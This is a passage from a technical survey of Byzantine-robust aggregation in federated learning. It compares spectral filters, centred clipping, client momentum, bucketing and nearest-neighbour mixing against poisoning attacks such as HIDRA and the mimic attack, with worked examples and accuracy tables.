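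The table shows the effect for a million coordinates with equal, independent noise. In each case, 10% of the clients are malicious, and the filter's threshold is √20 times the largest honest variance.

| | 100 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Random error of the honest average | about 100σ | about 10σ |
| Bias of the coordinate-wise median | 140σ | 140σ |
| Largest honest variance in one direction | 11,300σ² | 133σ² |
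| Largest shift of every coordinate that passes the filter | 0.75σ | 0.08σ |
| Bias from that shift | 75σ | 8σ |

With 100 clients, the filter's bias is about half the median's, and both biases are similar in size to the noise the average would have without attackers. With 10,000 clients, the noise and the filter's bias both shrink by a factor of about ten while the median's bias stays the same, so the filter is clearly better.

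When clients are scarce, the filter can guarantee that attackers add an error of no greater order of magnitude than the honest clients' random error. This is a good result for a single estimate, because random error would limit its precision even without attackers. It is less reassuring over many rounds, because the attackers' errors can add up while random errors largely cancel out. A shift of 0.75σ is also not much smaller than the 1σ shift that did so much damage in the experiments of Baruch and colleagues.

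The filter therefore suits large groups of phones better than a consortium of a few dozen hospitals, unless the hospitals' updates are much less noisy.

### Filters in training

Su and Xu brought this line of work into distributed training in 2018, in the sequel to their paper with Chen on the geometric median of means. They used a high-dimensional robust mean estimator, which reduced the order of the error from √(df/N) to √(d/N) + √(f/N), where d is the number of weights, f the number of attackers and N the number of training examples. When there are fewer attackers than weights, the second term is smaller than the first, so the error has the same order as without an attack. This showed that the extra factor of √f was unnecessary, at least for convex problems.

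In their 2022 paper on optimal statistical rates, Zhu and colleagues proved nearly optimal rates for federated learning with strongly convex losses, assuming only a limit on the covariance of the honest updates. For α = 0.1 and a million coordinates, the best possible error under that assumption is of order 0.3σ, while coordinate-wise rules may be off by 316σ. As with the filter's basic guarantee, getting near 0.3σ takes enough data to make the random error equally small.

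Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a simpler spectral defence, *Divide-and-Conquer*, in the same 2021 paper as their Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks. The server picks a random sample of the coordinates, finds their direction of largest variance, and discards the clients whose updates lie furthest out along it. It repeats this with new samples and averages the updates from clients that were never discarded. Sampling reduces the computation, and an attack that shifts every coordinate is visible in any sample. An attack concentrated on one coordinate is easier to miss, since a sample of 1% of the coordinates has a 1% chance of including it. The server also discards a fixed number of clients each time, so it loses honest updates when nobody attacks.

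According to *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the known weakness of such defences is that an attacker who knows which directions honest updates usually vary in can keep the malicious update within them.

### An attack on updates cut into chunks

The filter has to find the direction of largest variance, and the textbook method computes a d × d covariance matrix to do so. For a model with a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion entries. Choudhary and colleagues report that finding the direction takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 coordinates. The time grows as d³, so a million coordinates would take nearly five years.

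Earlier implementations therefore cut each update into chunks of, say, 1,000 coordinates, filtered each chunk separately and joined the results. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, that exploits this:

1. In each chunk, the attackers compute the average of the honest updates, or estimate it from their own.
2. They all send the same vector, which differs from that average in the direction that brings the result closer to zero.
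3. They make the difference as large as possible while keeping the variance just below the threshold, so the filter stops without removing anything.

On a single chunk with many more clients than coordinates, this attack moves the average by about 0.6σ for α = 0.1 and a threshold of √20. That is close to the maximum the filter's guarantee allows, so the guarantee cannot be improved much. But a model with a million weights has 1,000 chunks, and 1,000 errors of 0.6σ in separate coordinates combine to √1,000 · 0.6σ, or about 20σ, so dividing the update makes the attack about 30 times as strong.

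Choudhary and colleagues conclude that chunking brings back an error of order √(αd), which removes the filter's main advantage over coordinate-wise rules. The error does grow with d in this way when the chunk size is fixed, but in the example the chunked filter's error is 20σ, a seventh of the median's 140σ.

Real updates are less uniform, which helps the attackers. One published implementation used the same threshold for all chunks, set from the noisiest chunk. In a chunk with a tenth of that noise, HIDRA can move the average by about six of that chunk's standard deviations. With 20% malicious clients, the attack reduced the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than five points in the same setting.

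They also argue that the computing time is a fundamental obstacle. They prove that, for a certain class of inputs, any fast aggregator with a dimension-free error would also give a fast way to approximate the direction of largest variance. This links the two problems but does not prove that either is hard. When there are few clients, the direction is easy to find. The server can compute it from the n × n table of dot products between all pairs of centred updates, which takes about n²d operations, the same order as Krum. For 100 clients and a million weights, that is 10¹⁰ operations instead of 10¹⁸, so a server with few clients does not need chunks.

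### Faster filters

For large groups of clients, n²d is also too slow. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), including two of HIDRA's three authors, developed a faster filter called RandEigen. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* describes it as the first with a dimension-free error bound and a running time close to nd.

It finds the direction with a fast randomised procedure. The usual procedure starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix, which stretches it most along the direction of largest variance. The server can do each multiplication without building the matrix, by taking the dot product of each centred update with the current vector and then adding up the updates weighted by these products.

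RandEigen also replaces the fixed threshold with a test for convergence. The server then doesn't need to know the variance of honest updates, which it could learn only from clean data. The change also removes the threshold that HIDRA targets.

RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the earlier filter with 1,000 coordinates, and more than 300 times as fast with over 8,000. It countered all ten attacks in the experiments, including HIDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points when nobody attacked. The theory covers only malicious shares below 1/12, or at most eight clients out of 100, but the filter also worked at 20%. However, HIDRA targets filters with fixed thresholds, so its failure is weak evidence that RandEigen would withstand an attacker who adapts to the convergence test.

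*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) compresses the updates into a short summary before testing them. It compares the variances in all directions with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the pattern pure random noise would produce, and treats large deviations as signs of an attack. Its claims need caution because the paper gives the largest supported model as 1.5 billion weights in one place and 345 million in another, and only sketches its proofs. It also assumes that honest updates follow the law even when clients hold very different data. But the law applies to independent noise, and a group of honest clients with similar unusual data would also break the pattern.

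### The normal subspace returns

SpectralKrum, the method of Tripathi and colleagues, is structured much like the traffic detector that ANTIDOTE repaired. The server keeps the last 50 aggregated updates and uses principal component analysis to find the few dozen directions in which they vary most. It projects each new client update onto this subspace and runs Krum on the projections, where distances are less noisy. It then takes the updates that Krum ranks best and rejects any whose residual, the part outside the subspace, is longer than 98% of the residuals in the stored history.

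Tripathi and colleagues tested SpectralKrum on CIFAR-10 with clients that held very different mixtures of classes. Ordinary Krum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across the attacks, less than the coordinate-wise median. SpectralKrum performed competitively against eight other rules when attackers reversed the sign of their updates. It had little advantage over simpler rules against flipped labels and the Min-Max attack, because these updates lie within the normal subspace and leave hardly any residual. The 2004 detector had missed a flood of traffic for the same reason.

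Because the server learns the subspace from its own past results, an attacker can also try to shift the subspace gradually. Tripathi and colleagues tested such an attack, called buffer drift, which closely resembles the Boiling Frog attack on network traffic. SpectralKrum held up comparatively well against it, though they warn that an attacker who imitates both the usual directions and the usual residuals could still get through. Lee and colleagues leave open a similar possibility for RandEigen, that attackers might bias each step too little to violate any limit on a single round's error and still reach their goal over the whole of training.

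## Centred clipping: small biases that add up over rounds

If 20% of the clients are malicious and shift every coordinate by 1σ, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are each off by about 0.3σ. That error is small for a single estimate, but it can recur in every round of training. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) studies the effect of this repetition and concludes that the server has to take each client's earlier behaviour into account. It proposes two remedies, client momentum and centred clipping.

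A constant bias b adds up to bT over T rounds, while the sum of independent honest errors grows only in proportion to √T.

| Rounds | Sum of a bias of 0.3σ | Typical sum of one honest client's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3σ | 1σ |
| 11 | 3.3σ | 3.3σ |
| 100 | 30σ | 10σ |
| 10,000 | 3,000σ | 100σ |

After 100 rounds, a bias too small to notice in any one round adds up to three times the accumulated noise. Averaging over 25 honest clients cuts the noise to a fifth, so the bias would dominate even sooner.

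*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) tested whether accumulation explains the success of the attack by Baruch and colleagues. The shifts in consecutive rounds pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical directions. When the attackers reversed the sign of the shift in every other round, a model trained with the trimmed mean converged normally, although each shift was as large as before.

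### Why the server needs to know who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no server can reach the optimum if it ignores which client sent which update. The proof uses two training problems that produce the same messages. Take a model with a single weight x and 1,000 clients, of which up to 60 may be malicious:

- In problem A, all clients are honest. A client's gradient is x − 10 with probability 1% and x otherwise. The average gradient is x − 0.1, so the best weight is 0.1.
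- In problem B, every honest client's gradient is x, so the best weight is 0. But in each round, about ten of the attackers send x − 10, with the exact number drawn at random to match problem A.

In both cases the server receives about ten copies of x − 10 and 990 copies of x, so it has to give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case.

The theorem covers every *permutation-invariant* algorithm, meaning one whose output stays the same if the clients swap their messages within a round. For any such algorithm there is a problem on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

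ασ²/L,

where L is the lower limit on the curvature of the loss. This holds even though all honest clients draw from the same distribution and their gradients are correct on average, with a variance of at most σ². The number of attackers must be at least 4(1 + ln t), a condition that 60 attackers meet for about a million rounds.

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median are all permutation-invariant, meaning that their output doesn't depend on which client sent which update. The same is true of a server that averages its own past aggregates. A server that keeps a record for each client can distinguish the two problems. In problem A, every client sends x − 10 in about one round in 100. In problem B, only the 60 attackers ever send it, each in about one round in six.

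Such records help only if the same clients are malicious throughout. Chen and colleagues allowed the attackers to control different clients in each round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the impossibility result applies to all algorithms in that case.

The theorem is consistent with the guarantees of Chen and Yin, which also leave an error that further training cannot remove. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than the theorem, describing the attacks as "eventually leading to divergence". In the theorem, the unavoidable error is a constant that becomes large only when the curvature L is small.

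### Bias without attackers

Rules that look for the middle of the updates can also fail when every client is honest. Suppose each client sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of many such values is close to zero, but the median of an odd number of them is always +1 or −1, and so is Krum's choice. These errors change sign at random, so they are noise rather than bias, but adding clients does not reduce them.

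Skewed data do bias the median, as the skewness term in Yin and colleagues' bound for the median implied. In another counterexample from Karimireddy and colleagues, honest values have the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, and their median is 0.28 standard deviations below their mean. This bias is nearly as large as the one from the attack above.

Karimireddy and colleagues also trained on an unbalanced version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before. Each of the 16 clients used one example per round. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum reached an accuracy of only about 75%, the share of the two most common classes, because the models never learned the other eight. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this problem. But they define the trimmed mean as dropping as many values at each end as there are attackers, so with no attackers it may have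 been the plain average.

They consider the median and Krum adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to a bell curve.

### Client momentum

With client momentum, each honest client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the new gradient and β is the momentum coefficient, a number below 1. With β = 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on.

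Suppose the model changes so slowly that the true gradient is practically constant. Averaging then leaves the true gradient as it is and multiplies the variance of the noise by

(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

For β = 0.9 this is 0.1/1.9, or about 5%, so the standard deviation falls from σ to 0.23σ. Attackers who want to stay within the spread of the honest updates must shrink their shifts by the same factor. The table shows the effect on a median when 20% of clients are malicious and always shift each coordinate by one standard deviation of what honest clients send.

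| | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of an honest update | 1σ | 0.23σ | 0.07σ |
| Bias of the median in one round | 0.32σ | 0.07σ | 0.02σ |
| Bias added over 100 rounds | 32σ | 7σ | 2σ |

At β = 0.9, attackers who keep shifting by 1σ would be more than four standard deviations from the honest average, so the server could recognise them as outliers.

Momentum was already a standard way to speed up training, but the server usually applied it. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) pointed out that having the workers apply it instead is equivalent only if the aggregation rule is linear, as averaging is. If the server takes the median before averaging over time, the gradients still contain the noise that hides the attackers when the median is taken.

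They measured the benefit by the *variance-norm ratio*, the variance of an honest update divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In the published version of the paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues say their method raises the variance while lowering this ratio. The usual form of momentum, mᵢ ← βmᵢ + gᵢ, can do both. With β = 0.9 and a constant true gradient, the variance grows by a factor of 5.3, but the update becomes ten times as long, so its squared length grows by a factor of 100. The ratio falls to 5.3% of its original value, as in the calculation above.

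*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) tested client momentum in 736 configurations, covering six defences and two attacks. Each configuration was run five times. Whenever an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum raised it, and in more than 60% of these cases it did so by at least 20%.

### Clipping around the previous aggregate

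Centred clipping is an aggregation rule that limits each client's influence without discarding anyone. The server uses the previous round's aggregate v as a centre and proceeds as follows:

1. For each client, compute the difference mᵢ − v between its update and the centre.
2. If the difference is longer than a radius τ, shorten it to length τ without changing its direction.
3. Average the n differences and add the result to v.

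In the ten-client example, suppose the previous aggregate was 0.9 and the radius is 0.5. The eight honest differences from that aggregate are all below 0.5 and sum to 0.8. Clipping reduces the differences of the two attackers who send 100 to 0.5 each, so the total is 1.8 and the new aggregate is 0.9 + 0.18 = 1.08. The result would be the same if they had sent a million. Clipping would also reduce the difference of an honest client that sent 3.0 to 0.5, whereas the trimmed mean would drop its value.

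The result depends on the centre. If the server starts from zero, all ten clients are at least 0.5 away and one pass returns 0.5. Repeating the procedure from there gives 0.94 after the second pass and 1.09 after the third. During training, a single pass from the previous aggregate is usually enough, and it needs little more computation than averaging.

In one pass, attackers can contribute at most ατ to the aggregate, or 0.1 in the example. A smaller radius reduces that limit but clips more of the honest updates, so Karimireddy and colleagues derive a radius that balances the two effects. It depends on the spread of the honest updates, the share of attackers and the possible error of the centre. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) object in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* that a server would not normally know these quantities.

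### Guarantee and experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if its expected squared error is at most cαρ², where c is a constant and ρ² is an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. A robust rule therefore has no error when there are no attackers. They show that no rule can achieve an error of lower order than αρ², and that centred clipping achieves this order for α up to 0.1.

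They prove the bound with c = 4,000 and made no attempt to optimise this constant. With 10% malicious clients, the bound allows an error of up to 20 times the distance ρ. Allouah and colleagues later proved a constant κ for the trimmed mean that corresponds to a c of about 4 for 100 clients and ten attackers.

Client momentum combined with any rule that is robust in this sense gives the following guarantee. Leaving out constants, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

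√((dσ²/T) · (1/n + α)).

This approaches zero as T grows, so training eventually reaches a point where the loss is flat, despite the attackers. The proof requires a smooth loss but no convexity, a fixed set of attackers, and honest clients with the same data distribution. The momentum coefficient has to approach 1 as the planned number of rounds increases, so that the noise that could hide an attack vanishes. With 100 clients and α = 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.11, compared with 0.01 without attackers. Ignoring constants, the attack therefore multiplies the number of rounds needed by 11.

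Client momentum gets around the impossibility result. Centred clipping alone does not, because it is permutation-invariant, meaning that its centre doesn't depend on which client sent which update. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with five attackers among 25 clients, the attack by Baruch and colleagues reduced the accuracy of every rule without momentum, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

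Accuracy changed little when Karimireddy and colleagues varied the clipping radius from 0.1 to 1,000. This may offer only limited reassurance, since at a radius of 1,000 the method probably clips only enormous updates and otherwise takes a plain average.

### Momentum with other aggregation rules

Farhadkhani and colleagues asked how much of the benefit depends on the aggregation rule. They require only that the rule's error be at most λ times the largest distance between any two honest updates. The trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and a variant of Krum all meet this condition for some λ if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. When clients use momentum, training with any of these rules reaches a point where the gradient is as small as desired, given enough rounds. This includes the rules that failed in the counterexamples, because noise in single gradients caused those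 failures, and momentum averages it out.

The proof accounts for two errors: the spread among the honest clients' momentums and their lag behind the current gradient. A higher β reduces the spread, which leaves attackers less room to bias the aggregate, but it increases the lag. The gradients in a momentum are on average nine rounds old at β = 0.9 and 99 rounds old at β = 0.99. The learning rate therefore has to fall as β rises, so that the model does not change much in that time.

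More than 7,560 training runs support the main claim. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five attackers, combining any of these rules with momentum of 0.99 gave about the same accuracy as training without an attack. Centred clipping was less consistent. Momentum of 0.99 helped it against the attack by Baruch and colleagues but made it much worse against flipped labels, although centred clipping could perform well with momentum of 0.9.

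### An attack that starts from the clipping centre

The attacks in those experiments place the malicious updates near the current honest average. Centred clipping measures distance from the previous aggregate instead, so part of the permitted radius goes to the gap between the two points. Özfatura and colleagues argue that the rule's good results depended on this mismatch. An attacker who knows the learning rate can work out the previous aggregate from the last two models that the server broadcast. Their attack, *relocated orthogonal perturbation*, uses it in every round:

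1. Choose a reference vector between the previous aggregate and the current honest average. In the experiments, it lay 90% of the way towards the previous aggregate.
2. Take a fixed vector, with a 1 in every coordinate, and remove the part that is parallel to the reference. What remains is perpendicular to it.
3. Scale this to the desired length, add it to the previous aggregate and send the result.

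If the length is no more than τ, the server doesn't clip the malicious update. Clipping also ignores direction, so the attackers can use the whole radius for the perpendicular shift. Momentum helps them because it makes the aggregates change slowly, so the shifts point in nearly the same direction from one round to the next.

Five of 25 clients were malicious. With β = 0.99, the setting that had worked best for centred clipping, the attack cut its accuracy by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset with 100 classes. The attack also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. A test based on angles would not have exposed the attackers, because at β = 0.9 and a radius of 1, the malicious updates had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the previous aggregate, compared with 0.07 for the honest average.

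The choice of radius may explain part of this success. Karimireddy and colleagues had advised reducing it in proportion to 1 − β, while Özfatura and colleagues list the same two radii, 0.1 and 1, for all levels of momentum. But a smaller radius can also hurt training, even without attackers. When honest clients held different mixtures of classes, centred clipping with a radius of 0.1 and β = 0.99 failed to converge on CIFAR-10.

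Their fix, *sequential centred clipping*, makes the centre harder to predict. The server sorts the clients by the angle between their updates and the previous aggregate, then forms small groups, each with a random mix of similar and dissimilar updates. It clips the average of one group at a time and moves the centre after each. This restored most of the lost accuracy. But the tests did not include an attack designed for the new rule, and the centre for the first group is still the previous aggregate, which attackers know.

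### Drift in a model and drift in a detector

Attackers at the edge of the clipping radius also shift the next round's centre. If the honest updates lie within the radius and have a constant average, this displacement has a limit of α/(1 − α) radii. The limit is the same for the centroid detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, because in both cases the centre moves towards the points just accepted.

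In the detector, the attack only displaces the centre. In federated learning, the server also applies the displaced aggregate to the model, where the change persists. The error in the aggregate stops growing after a few rounds, but the model moves a little further every round. Attackers can therefore repeat the same small shift, whereas the Boiling Frog attackers had to add more chaff each week because the detector used no data older than a week.

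The pull of honest gradients can stop the model's drift, as it does in the analysis by Chen and colleagues, because clients recompute their gradients at the current weights. Suppose the aggregate has a constant bias of 0.3σ, the learning rate is 0.01 and the loss has a curvature of 1. The model then settles at a distance of 0.3σ from the optimum. If the curvature is only 0.01, it settles at 30σ and takes tens of thousands of rounds to get there. Until then, the drift is almost proportional to the number of rounds. Neural networks typically have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so honest gradients limit drift less in those directions than in a convex model.

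Honest network traffic has no such corrective effect, because it does not depend on what the detector has learned.

### Adaptive clipping

Many systems clip updates before aggregating them, usually by limiting their length, which is clipping with zero as the centre. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, found that a fixed limit helps against some attacks but is useless or harmful against others. Their method, Adaptive Robust Clipping, adjusts the limit during training and preserves the guarantees of the aggregation rule it is used with. It helped most when clients' data differed widely and the attacks were severe. The theoretical improvement applies only if the model starts from good initial weights.

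The limit can be set from the updates themselves in several ways. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) uses the median length of all updates received so far, which a minority of enormous updates cannot raise far. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) sets a new limit in each round and shortens any update that exceeds it to the length of the shortest one. This greatly reduces the influence of exaggerated updates, but an attacker who sends an update close to zero could cause every honest update above the limit to be shortened to almost nothing, unless an earlier filter had removed the attacker.

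Theoretical results still tend to rely on quantities that the server cannot observe. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024), which studies clients that exchange updates directly with one another, notes that the ideal threshold from earlier work requires knowing exactly which clients are honest. The practical version has a larger error bound. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) analyses a single pass of centred clipping, but assumes that the centre is no further from the honest average than a typical honest update is.

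In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce a bias that remains even with a well-chosen radius. A clipped attacker still pulls on the aggregate with force τ, which is why the ten-client example gave 1.08 instead of 1.0. Their rule minimises a loss that grows with the squared distance up to a threshold and is constant beyond it, so an update beyond the threshold has no pull. The rule also works if the server has only an estimate of the number of attackers. But an honest client with very unusual data would lose its influence too, which is the swamping that centred clipping was meant to avoid.

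### Clients that come and go

Client momentum works best if every client takes part in every round. If the server samples only a few clients each time, attackers may occasionally be in the majority. When a server draws four clients from 20 that include five attackers, at least three of the four are malicious in about 3% of rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes a *shift-back* attack for such rounds, in which the attackers send the difference between the initial model and the current one to undo all training so far. In tests on MNIST with 20 clients, five of them malicious, no aggregation rule withstood this attack without clipping. Clipping limits the damage from a single round, so the honest majorities in other rounds can repair it. According to the thesis, however, other attacks might do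 more harm with clipping than without it.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) adapts momentum to partial participation and includes tests with centred clipping on 25 clients. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies robust aggregation to the client momentums in Muon, a newer optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum before each step.

Differences between honest clients' data are a harder problem. Averaging over time reduces the noise in a client's gradients, but not the part that comes from its particular data. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) warns that these clients' momentums drift apart, which can weaken robust aggregation or make it fail.

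## Bucketing and neighbour mixing: honest clients who look like outliers

Most of the guarantees so far assume that honest updates scatter around a common centre. When the clients' data differ, there is no such centre, and robust rules can fail even without an attack.

Suppose all ten clients are honest, and seven send 0 while three send 1. The mean is 0.3, but the median is 0. A trimmed mean with f = 3 drops the three 1s and three of the 0s, so it also returns 0. Krum and the geometric median return 0 too. All these rules treat three honest clients as outliers, which is called swamping. If this happens in every round, the server in effect trains the model for the other seven clients only.

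The ignored group can include almost half of the clients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an odd number of clients that each hold −1 or 1, split as evenly as possible. The true mean is close to zero, but the median, Krum and the geometric median all return the majority value. This error has the same sign in every round, so it accumulates, unlike the random errors in the last section's similar example.

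In another experiment, 20 honest clients trained a digit recogniser on MNIST. Some digits were much rarer than others, and each client held examples of only one or a few digits. Averaging reached an accuracy of 98.8%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The accuracies of the two medians correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. When every client had the same mixture of digits, all the rules reached about 98%.

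Attackers can create an imbalance with the *mimic attack*, also from Karimireddy and colleagues, in which all malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. Suppose four honest clients send 0, four send 1, and two attackers copy a 0. The median drops from 0.5 to 0, while the mean drops only to 0.4. A server could spot exact copies, but attackers could disguise them with a little noise. With five mimics among 25 clients, Krum's accuracy fell to 37% and the median's to 64%, while averaging still reached 93%.

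### Two situations the server cannot tell apart

No aggregation rule can avoid all error when clients differ. Suppose a model has a single weight w and ten clients, of which up to two may be malicious. Eight clients always send the gradient w, as an honest client would if the best weight for its data were 0. The other two always send w − 1, as an honest client would if the best weight for its data were 1.

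- In the first situation, all ten clients are honest. The average gradient is w − 0.2, so the best weight is 0.2.
- In the second, the last two are attackers who have no such data but compute every message as if they did. The best weight for the eight honest clients is 0.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must arrive at the same weight. The best compromise is 0.1, which is 0.1 away from the optimum in each case. In this example the length of the honest clients' average gradient equals the distance from the optimum, so its squared length is at least 0.01 in one of the two cases.

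If a share α of the clients is suspicious, the two optima are α apart and the squared gradient is at least α²/4. In the first situation, the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average, G², is α(1 − α). The unavoidable error is therefore αG²/(4(1 − α)), slightly more than the general lower bound of αG²/4 that Wang and colleagues quote from earlier work.

Keeping records of each client got around the impossibility result in the last section, but it does not help here because even the complete records are identical. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for every algorithm, including randomized ones, however many gradients the clients compute.

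They also describe an exception, which arises when a single model can fit every client's data perfectly. As training approaches that model, all honest gradients shrink to zero. The differences between honest gradients vanish too, so attackers can no longer hide behind them. Large neural networks often have enough weights to fit the data this way, but the one-weight model above does not, because no single weight suits both groups.

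Their theorem for this case requires G² to be at most B² times the squared length of the average gradient, with B² < 1/(60cα), where c is the constant in the rule's error bound. With 10% attackers (α = 0.1) and c = 4, which is about the trimmed mean's value, B² must be below 1/24. Honest gradients could then typically differ from their average by only about a fifth of its length, which is a strict limit for clients with different data.

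### Bucketing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed *bucketing* as a remedy. In every round, the server does the following:

1. It shuffles the clients and divides them into groups, or buckets, of s.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule to the averages.

Chen, Su and Xu had also averaged updates in groups, but they fixed the groups before training and wanted to reduce sampling noise. Bucketing draws new groups each round, so an unusual client gets different partners and has a chance to influence the result.

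With seven 0s, three 1s and buckets of two, there are two possible outcomes. If each 1 shares a bucket with a 0, the five averages are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and their median is 0.5. If two of the 1s share a bucket, the averages are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the median is 0. The first outcome has a probability of two thirds, so over many rounds the median averages 0.33, close to the honest mean of 0.3.

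This improvement reduces the number of attackers the server can withstand. If the three clients that sent 1 were malicious and sent a million instead, they would land in three different buckets in two thirds of the rounds, and the median in those rounds would be 500,000. Without bucketing, it would be 0. The median of ten values can withstand four attackers, but the median of five buckets can withstand only two. In general, bucketing requires f < n/(2s), which means fewer than 25% attackers for buckets of two and fewer than 12.5% for buckets of four.

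In return, the expected squared distance between two honest averages is 1/s of that between two single honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if the server makes the buckets as large as the number of attackers permits, the geometric median and Krum achieve an expected squared error of the best possible order. The share of attackers must stay below one half for the geometric median and below a quarter for Krum. For the coordinate-wise median, the error bound they prove has an extra factor of d.

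The table shows MNIST accuracies with and without buckets of two. The first test has rare digits and no attackers. The second uses the mimic attack, with all digits equally common.

| Rule | Rare digits | Rare digits, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
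| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing improved every rule that had failed, but none clearly beat plain averaging in these two tests. These rules are useful only against other attacks, such as reversed gradients.

Karimireddy and colleagues recommended centred clipping for practical use because it performed consistently well. They set its radius to 10/(1 − β), which is 100 at β = 0.9. That is probably large enough to keep the result close to the plain average in these tests.

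### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Nearest-neighbour mixing* (NNM), which Allouah and colleagues introduced in the same paper as (f, κ)-robustness, uses groups of similar updates instead of random groups. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the n averages.

With seven 0s, three 1s and f = 2, each average covers eight clients. A client that sent 0 gets the average of seven 0s and one 1, which is 0.125. A client that sent 1 gets the average of three 1s and five 0s, which is 0.375. The median of the mixed values is 0.125, which is closer to the honest mean than 0. The result depends on how many attackers the server allows for:

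| f | Median | Median after mixing | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At f = 3, mixing does not help, and no other rule with a finite κ would either, because the seven clients that agree might be the only honest ones. Bucketing could return 0.33 on average only because it no longer protected against three attackers. A server that expects few attackers can give unusual clients more influence.

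Mixing brings the honest clients' updates close together because any two lists of n − f clients share at least n − 2f members, so two mixed updates differ in at most f of the n − f updates they average. If q attackers get into an honest client's list, they displace at least q honest clients whose updates are at least as far from that client's update as the attackers' are. The distance between honest updates therefore limits the attackers' influence on the average.

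Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns a rule with constant κ into one with a constant of at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

With 100 clients and one attacker, mixing reduces the median's constant from about 4.1 to 0.41. With mixing, the constants of the median, the geometric median and Krum all approach zero as the share of attackers does. Their error after long training is then of order (f/n)G², which matches the order of the lower bound. Unlike the guarantee for bucketing, this one does not depend on favourable random draws, and it holds as long as the share of attackers stays a fixed margin below one half. Finding the neighbours takes about n²d operations, as in Krum.

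The bound weakens as attackers become more common. With ten attackers among 100 clients, κ′ for the median is 5.4, slightly worse than the 5.1 without mixing. Wang and colleagues point out that the formula guarantees an improvement only if the share of attackers is below κ/(8 + 9κ). This limit is about 9% for the median and always less than one ninth.

Mixing nevertheless helped in experiments where a much larger share of clients was malicious. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and gave most clients images of only a few of the ten digits. They tried five attacks, including mimicry and the attack by Baruch and colleagues. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most.

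| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Averaging without attackers reached 98.0%, 19 points more than the best combination achieved under attack. These figures are the highest test accuracies at any point in training, so they overstate how well every method performs. The number of attackers was also the most that bucketing can withstand here, since they could contaminate four of the nine buckets. Trimming the four highest and four lowest of nine values leaves only the median, so the bucketed median and trimmed mean have the same accuracy.

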